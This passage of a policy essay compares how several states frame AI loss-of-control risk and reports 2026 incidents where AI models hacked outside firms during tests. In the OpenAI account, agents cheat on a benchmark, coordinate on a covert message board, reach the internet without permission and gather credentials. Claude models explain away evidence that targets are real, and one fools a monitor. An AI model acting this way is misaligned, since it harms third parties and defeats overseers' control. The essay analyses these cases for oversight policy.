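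The Chinese text is more explicit than the official English translation about the fear of falling behind. The translation reads "stagnation leads to insecurity", but the Chinese sentence means that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all. That sentence is about the whole economy, but it ranks the dangers much as Hegseth did. The Chinese text also states that other countries still control some of the core technologies China needs, which the translation omits.

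Senior Chinese leaders have talked about control more directly. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". A few months earlier, at Davos, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had compared AI to a car on a motorway, saying that the driver can't comfortably accelerate without knowing that the brakes work.

"Controllable" is ambiguous in Chinese policy, however. The white paper also uses the term for supply chains that do not depend on foreigners, so a leader who calls for controllable AI may want systems that obey people, systems that foreign suppliers can't cut off, or both.

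### A Chinese warning about machines that compete for control

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document from September 2025, leaves less doubt. It comes from two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. One of them, TC260, writes technical standards. Experts from laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework.

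According to the framework, AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the framework's warning that systems might then obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". RepliBench tests for behaviours close to the first two. No American agency has published anything so explicit in its threat assessments or orders.

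The drafters proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They did not explain how one-click control would stop a system that had already copied itself to other computers.

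The framework also uses "loss of control" in a second sense, to mean losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might get from an AI model. Here, as in some American defence documents, the phrase describes an ordinary risk from adversaries.

### AI that escapes people and AI that offends the Party

The Party's political control is a separate matter. The white paper describes China's approach to security as "grounded in political security", and says the country must keep Party leadership and the socialist system intact. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

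Testing whether a model follows those rules reveals almost nothing about whether its developer can control it. A chatbot that criticises the Party at a user's request breaks the rules even if its developer can correct it or switch it off at any time. If a model escaped control by copying itself onto other people's servers, it could still recite official slogans and say nothing the censors would object to.

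Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Chinese Communist Party's. The Party's desire to control society therefore gives it a reason to fear losing control of AI, and that reason may be more dependable than a general concern for humanity. But the same priority could leave evaluators spending most of their time on political speech.

### Are the Chinese warnings for show?

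There are obvious reasons to be sceptical of the framework. It is not binding, and China released it with an official English translation at a time when it wanted a larger role in setting global AI rules. Beijing could use it to look responsible without slowing any company.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. The Cyberspace Administration released it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. Within four months of the first version's release in 2024, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

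The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The grade depends on how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal standard. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, with a new article that supports AI development and calls for better monitoring of its risks.

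China's measures are more than talk, but they do not yet protect against loss of control. Labelling a synthetic video does not help contain an AI agent. The grades will matter if companies have to prove that their shutdown controls work before releasing a system in the top grade. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's testing of frontier risks lags behind America's, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

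Other Chinese security bodies have said less about loss of control. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, has mostly used its public messages on AI to warn about leaked secrets, foreign spying and deepfakes. These are familiar counter-intelligence concerns, though the ministry may have wider concerns in private.

### Weapons that nobody can stop

The Cyberspace Administration has no authority over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. China has addressed the control of autonomous weapons mainly in diplomatic papers. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that such weapons have five basic features: they are lethal, they work without any human involvement from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

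Two of these five features, the missing off switch and the unexpected learning, match loss of control almost exactly. But hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. A treaty based on this definition would leave China and everyone else free to build autonomous weapons that have a stop button. The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons much more broadly.

In another paper in 2021, China called for people to keep control over weapons that use AI. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, neither paper sets out tests or names officials who must approve a weapon. The Chinese army may have secret rules that do so. It also has a political reason to want such rules, because the Party demands absolute command over its forces. A weapon that chose its own targets against orders would violate that command as well as endanger troops.

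### The four questions put to the three countries

| Question | Britain | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Terrorists and hostile states, then autonomous AI with no stated owner | Unreliable AI and those who misuse it; in the exercise, also rivals and rogue AI | Foreign powers and threats to Party rule, and in the framework also AI that competes with people |
| Remedy | Tests of frontier models and research on alignment | Research at home; the exercise's organisers want emergency plans and international limits | Technical standards, risk grades and emergency shutdown controls |
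| Who is responsible for loss of control | The AI Security Institute studies it, but nobody has a stated power to halt a system | Nobody, though a safety institute does research | The Cyberspace Administration for civilian AI, and no publicly named official for weapons |
| What gives way when speed and control conflict | Unstated | Unstated by the government; the organisers would slow down if rivals did too | Usually control, in Sheehan and Singer's judgement |

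In all three countries, civilian bodies publish most of the practical work on loss of control, while the security services mainly describe threats. This gives the work to people who understand the technology and have less reason to blame every failure on an enemy. In an emergency, however, researchers who recognised that a system was escaping would have to persuade police, spies or soldiers to act. In June 2026 the United States took the opposite approach by giving the NSA the leading role in reviewing new models. The NSA can act on secret intelligence and has long experience of defending networks, but it mainly deals with foreign adversaries.

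## The AI incidents of 2026 and the government's response

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several American companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, with no enemy involved. The Institute for Security and Technology had conceded in February that hard evidence was still missing, but by August officials interested in self-inflicted risk had real events to study.

Most of the break-ins began during tests of how well a model can hack. In these tests, a company gives the model a practice target and tells it to break in. Testers normally remove the safeguards meant to keep the public version from hacking. The model should be running in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer from which it can't reach real systems.

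### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. An AI agent carried out the attack, and the company did not know who was behind it, according to Fortune (2026). Its staff first tried to respond with a model from a leading American laboratory, but the model's guardrails against hacking hindered them, so they switched to an open-source model from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

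On 21 July OpenAI, an American company, announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. RAND's players had faced the same kind of uncertainty in their exercise, but Hugging Face learned who was responsible within days because OpenAI noticed the activity and came forward. If OpenAI had missed it, Hugging Face might have spent months looking for a criminal or a foreign state.

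OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May:

- **12 May:** During training, an AI agent that should have worked alone left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Others later used the system as a message board.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May.
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashed the shared system. The security team rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board.
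- **8 July:** The agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.
- **10 to 12 July:** Agents found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, and went on to take over parts of the company's systems.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

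The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't raise their scores.

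OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment and attributed it to cheating for rewards, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency for agents to adopt one another's goals. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over whether to harm real infrastructure, and a different agent then posted approval to proceed, with a six-minute deadline. Unlike the Patriot battery's computer in 2003, these agents had an aim, and some of their written reasoning showed that they recognised they might be exceeding their limits.

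OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, delayed some training and called the incident a "warning shot". It expected other developers' models, including open-source ones, to be as capable soon. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before admitting the break-in, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

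### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. In all four cases an outside partner had built the test, and the instructions told the Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

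| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
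| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had been wrongly connected to the internet, and it appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real. The model carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. The company now blamed two kinds of misalignment: reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue, and a reckless willingness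 to do harm to finish a task.

This revision affects what a government should do. Better network security will fix the problem if the only fault is a bad connection, but if the model also explains away evidence that it is harming real people, another mistake in its environment could lead to another attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

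Anthropic also gave reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. It said its models had stuck to their assigned tasks, worked alone and made no attempt to hide what they did. It thought similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where users are not telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Other cases in Britain, at Meta and at Google

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a configuration error could not explain the incident.

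Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached beyond a test environment, and CNN reported that the model had hacked another company. In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems, three of them according to the Indian Express. News also broke that month that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

These cases fall short of a full loss of control. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in early July, but it could end the tests once it understood what was happening. Stix and colleagues would probably call that a "deviation", since the known damage was limited. On the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, similar behaviour at several companies suggests Level 3 out of 5. The scale does not fit these cases neatly, because the models were in testing and the live systems belonged to other people. But OpenAI's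 agents collected login details and access well beyond their limits, which is unauthorised resource acquisition, the indicator for which the Institute's evidence had been weakest.

### A kill switch that would not have required a report

On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

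The bill names an official who could halt a system, whereas the Pentagon's orders and the defence law for 2026 leave open who could do so. It is less useful on reporting. Companies would have to report only certain serious events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction or a loss of control, and only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". All the break-ins disclosed that summer happened in tests, so the companies would probably not have had to report them.

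The timing may explain this gap. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public, and the sponsors may not have reconsidered the exemption since. They would need to, because in July OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents, but neither it nor the government had a clear picture of what they were doing.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, including today's chatbots. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

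Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes problems

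Under the first layer, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". That wording addresses self-inflicted risk, in which a company's own model does something nobody asked for. Trump's June order, NSPM-11, had already told agencies to make sure the AI in national security systems was controllable. The accord applies to the companies that build the models.

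The second and fourth layers also apply to what went wrong at OpenAI, where an internal team saw warning signs in May that did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A board committee would give such warnings another route to people who could act on them.

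The accord has no legal force, and the signatories said only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

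The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development earlier that month, described the accord as only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord does make the companies responsible for preventing another break-in, but it gives no security agency a duty to check that they do so.

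### What the Super Intelligence Force is for

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump put an intelligence official in charge of AI policy. He announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, whom the Senate had confirmed as Director of National Intelligence in July. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance among the other members.

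The Force's tasks come from Trump's announcement, its charter, Clayton's description of its report, and its first meeting on 15 October. At that meeting the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Sorted by the danger they address, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" | Falling behind a rival |
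| Plan responses to "SI-enabled threats to our society" | Mainly people who misuse AI, though a rogue system could count |
| Prevent overregulation that would stifle innovation and competition | Neither, since this protects speed |
| Review how the government handles disclosures of security breaches | Both, since a breach can come from a hacker or from a company's own model |
| Study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Mainly attackers, but also models that break out of tests |
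| Study biosecurity and technology that can be used for good or harm | Mainly people who misuse AI |
| Study "model control and accountability" | Mainly failures of American systems |

Only the last task is chiefly about losing control, and it came from the October meeting, not from Trump's announcement. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the announcement was about leading the world and protecting Americans' interests. The phrase "SI-enabled threats" also fits best when somebody uses AI as a tool. It doesn't fit very well when a model attacks a company because it is stuck on a test.

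The Force is still a real change for the intelligence agencies, because their director now deals directly with American AI companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force is to recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers, so it will have trouble enforcing that warning against a company that does not report an incident.

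Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He would know the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, because American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body of this kind. That body can fine and expel members because securities law backs its rules and the commission supervises it. An AI equivalent without such a law would depend on its members to comply voluntarily.

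The deadline for the Force's own report is uncertain. Clayton said when the Force was announced that the report was due within 120 days, which would mean by 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the members adopted the charter on 15 October, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

### What the president said from September to November

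Trump's view of the danger from AI changed over the autumn, though less than some of his remarks suggest. On 14 September, days after Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the accord and compared it to a constitution, but on the same day he promised not to "stifle" AI, which he thinks will outdo the Industrial Revolution.

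In early November he went further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The November condition is the most informative of these statements because it shows that Trump would accept or reject a guardrail based on its effect on the race, whether or not it prevented another break-in. Taken literally, the condition is fairly lenient, since a country can slow down a good deal before it falls far behind. Clayton set a stricter condition, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejecting a coordinated slowdown in an interview with CNBC.

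The administration is also divided. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department manages these reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry more that new rules would slow development or hurt competition. Kupor said that nobody disagreed with the president on the main point, that "we need to win".

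### Deadlines for December and January

The accord contained no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the Force met the six signatories. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

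Outsiders can check some of this, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release several new models before the auditor reports.

Kupor and other officials think securities law could make audits and board reports work nearly as well as regulation, because directors who have read that a model is dangerous would find it risky to tell investors that it is safe. That gives companies a reason to be honest about the danger, but it doesn't oblige them to stop developing the model. Anthropic's leaked prospectus already warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company has continued to develop it.

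### A new official concern, or an old one with new examples?

There is a reasonable case that the incidents changed official thinking. Within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, the president had signed a document asking companies to monitor alignment, and a body led by the Director of National Intelligence had commissioned a study of model control. The March threat assessment contained nothing comparable. But the incidents don't explain all of the change. Klare dates the administration's more cautious stance to the two June orders, which came before any of the companies had disclosed a break-in.

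At least as much evidence suggests that officials fitted the incidents into concerns they already had. The Force's stated purpose is American leadership, and Trump and Clayton both judge safety measures by their effect on the race. In November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from Clayton's. Its job, Bonk (2026) reports in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, is to ensure that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", though nobody had manipulated the models that broke into Hugging Face.

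Treating the incidents as a cybersecurity problem is more defensible. The victims suffered ordinary intrusions, and Anthropic believes that its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But OpenAI's agents got round their isolation twice, and the British testers had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. Better barriers would reduce the number of accidents but would not change what a model does when it finds a gap.

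Since the incidents, American officials have been willing to discuss self-inflicted risk, but preventing it is still not a security agency's job. The companies check themselves, and no official has gained the power to stop a model. The Force could partly change that in February by recommending that companies be required to report break-ins that happen during tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave out such break-ins.

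## Why the agencies look outward, and whether they are right to

After the break-ins of 2026, President Trump and his intelligence director still judged safety measures mainly by their effect on the race with China. Researchers have variously explained this outward focus by how states define threats, how armed forces treat their own accidents, and who gains from talk of a race. These explanations don't show that officials are wrong to look outward. A policy can have poor motives and still be sensible, so the arguments for it need to be examined separately.

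### A danger with an enemy is easier to act on

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out *securitisation theory*, an account of how an issue becomes a matter of security. Someone with authority describes the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually their country. If the audience accepts this description, whether or not the threat is real, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or exemption from rules.

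If the theory is right, officials who present AI as a security matter are likely to name an enemy, stress urgency and ask to skip normal procedures. A danger without an enemy would probably be harder to present as a security matter. Buzan and Wæver noted that people rally to a nation more readily than to humanity, perhaps because a nation has a clear rival.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts from government bodies, experts and the press. They found that security bodies tended to write about adversaries, while the Biden White House wrote more about managing risks. In an NSCAI report that mentioned China 696 times, about 11 percent of the labels they gave to passages were for military themes and about 3 percent were for regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under 2 percent were for military themes and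 about 20 percent were for regulation. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, since regulating is much of what such an order is for. Most of the texts that stressed threats also date from Trump's first term, so the president's politics may explain part of the difference.

The USCC's 2024 proposal and Hegseth's 2026 strategy both fit the theory closely. The commissioners named China and asked for priority over other customers, and Hegseth stressed speed and created a board to waive rules. The theory also explains why people who take rogue AI seriously often describe it, oddly, as an enemy. The Los Alamos researchers called it a new class of attacker, and the head of MI5 brought it up right after mentioning "inhuman" adversaries.

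Biden's 2024 memorandum fits this pattern less well. It was a national security order, but the risks it listed were mostly failures at home, and agencies could not simply skip its rules. Security agencies can evidently write about dangers that don't come from an enemy when a president tells them to.

Treating AI as a security matter can also help with control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, which would also keep the weights from terrorists and might slow an uncontrolled spread of the technology. But they also cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason states had failed to act together on threats to all humanity. Fear of losing control of AI may lead a government to tighten its own rules, but if it fears losing to China more,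 it has a reason to loosen them.

### How American nuclear forces treated their own accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and compared two views of dangerous technology. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises both. Optimists hold that a well-designed organisation that puts safety first can run a hazardous system almost without accidents. Pessimists follow the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can understand it.

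Sagan found that the nuclear forces matched the pessimists' description. Safety was one goal among several, and denial and faulty reporting hindered learning. In the 1970s, for example, the Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

In September 1980, a 21-year-old repairman dropped a socket from his wrench down a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It pierced the missile, fuel sprayed out, and the resulting explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. David Livingston, one of two mechanics who had gone in to stop the leak, died of his injuries. Sagan writes in *On the Brink* (The American Scholar) that the Air Force blamed Livingston for switching on a fan without orders, which the other mechanic strongly disputed. The secretary of the Air Force called the missile "a perfectly safe system to operate". Even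 so, the accident and others like it eventually led to safer fuel, explosives and warheads.

Sagan also warned that extra safeguards can make people careless. In 2007 a bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed somebody else had checked them. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of protection at each AI company, and staff in each layer could make the same assumption about the other three.

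If security agencies handle AI as the Air Force handled warheads, they are likely to see testing as competing for time and money, keep poor records of near misses, and blame individuals when something goes wrong. Hegseth's strategy fits the first two predictions. He listed testing among possible "blockers" and had officials track how much people use AI, but not how often it fails. It is too early to check the third, because the Pentagon has not published an account of a serious failure by one of its new AI systems.

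The AI companies' record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's early warning signs did not reach the people who needed them, much as Sagan would expect. But OpenAI soon admitted the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic corrected its first, more flattering account of its own incidents. The companies had outside victims who could have exposed them, so they were under more pressure to be candid than an agency that can classify its failures.

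### Who gains from talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that, whether or not there was a race, talk of one could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They suggested describing AI in ways that would promote cooperation instead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since examined the origins of the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world, and concluded that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this conclusion and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats, though they think some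 of the people involved believe what they say.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, found that major AI companies used national security language when the government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, told officials that "technological dynamism and open markets" served the country's security. The paper argues that such language turns an ordinary policy choice with several reasonable options into a question of national survival.

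If commercial and political interests drive talk of an AI race, the claims should go beyond the evidence and come from people who would benefit from faster AI development. The USCC's proposal fits the first prediction well, because the commissioners offered almost no evidence that China was racing to AGI. It partly fits the second, since leading AI and cloud companies would have received the multiyear contracts. The NSCAI is a harder case, because its members included technology executives but also wanted talks with China about the dangers.

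In September 2026, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while the heads of several AI companies were backing a slowdown. His position is difficult to explain as the result of company lobbying. Companies may have helped to spread the idea of an AI race, but politicians now use it for their own purposes.

The government has not always acted as if it believed in the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would be strange if officials thought losing the race meant national ruin.

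A simpler explanation is that officials react to events. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that national security leaders "rarely get to choose what to care about". The September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an administration's plans. Until the summer of 2026, the AI incidents best known in security circles were carried out by human attackers. The Hugging Face break-in changed that, and official interest in controlling models grew soon after.

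### The case for looking outward

Hostile use of AI is well documented. One example is the extortion campaign that Gabbard described to senators. Anthropic reported another in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded at a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

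The public evidence of theft is less clear. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. The following month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries and train their own models on the answers. These cases show determined efforts to copy American AI, but neither is a proven case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think capable states may be able to steal weights despite strict security, and cite Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a precedent.

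American law also directs intelligence agencies mainly at foreigners. A country needs people to watch hostile states whatever happens in its own laboratories, and it makes sense for them to specialise. But this argument justifies the agencies' outward focus only if some other body watches the laboratories with comparable powers, and no American official can order a company to switch off a dangerous model. The argument also does not apply to Hegseth, whose department uses the systems in question, or to the USCC, whose main recommendation was an American project.

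A broader argument is that a country gains little from being cautious alone. A superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from a laboratory in California, however carefully the Californian laboratory had tested its own system. If several countries can build such a system, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful of them.

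Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this to argue for racing as a safety measure in a June 2024 essay. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up part of its lead to spend more time on alignment. A country that is two years ahead can delay for six months and keep its lead, but one that is two weeks ahead would fall behind.

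Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety work. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Hegseth's strategy supports their view, because it sets aside no time for safety work when America is ahead. A lead makes a country safer only if the country uses it to slow down, and no American agency has said when it would do so.

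Talk of a race could also create the one that officials fear. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to start if American leaders keep insisting that the race is under way.

### The trap in the argument for a race

Katzke and Futerman accepted, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They concluded that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous to the country that enters it.

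The first danger is war. If China shared these beliefs, it would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman found only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides the project. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
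- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and there is no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

The last possibility is especially awkward for Aschenbrenner, because the lead that he wanted for safety would give China a reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely it is overall, but argued that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, it would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's as well, so its makers would have no defence if it escaped. To give a decisive advantage, the system would also have to improve so quickly that rivals could neither catch up nor intervene, which would leave engineers very little time to work out how to control it. Competition would also draw money and people away from control research.

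The third danger is that a few officials or executives could use AI to seize power at home, even if the AI stayed under human control. They would command a system stronger than any army, including their own country's. The United States might therefore lose its democracy as a result of winning a race meant to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman also argued that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides would rather hold back but will race if they expect the other to. This differs from the common view that states are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative scores give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections could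 therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

That conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. A leader who felt sure of controlling a superintelligence might score racing alone at 15, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Racers and their critics therefore disagree partly about how likely the winner is to lose control, and the agencies' public documents do not estimate that likelihood.

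Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a situation in which a state would choose to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, building it looks like the smaller risk. An agreement that China would also hold back could lower the 20 percent chance enough to make holding back the smaller risk.

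Such an agreement would need reliable checks on compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about these because a superintelligence project would currently need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

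The trap argument is also limited to races to superintelligence, such as the crash programme the USCC proposed. It does not apply to a government that simply wants its industry and armed forces to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without joining such a race. Most of Hegseth's strategy is about adopting commercial models quickly, so its critics need a different argument.

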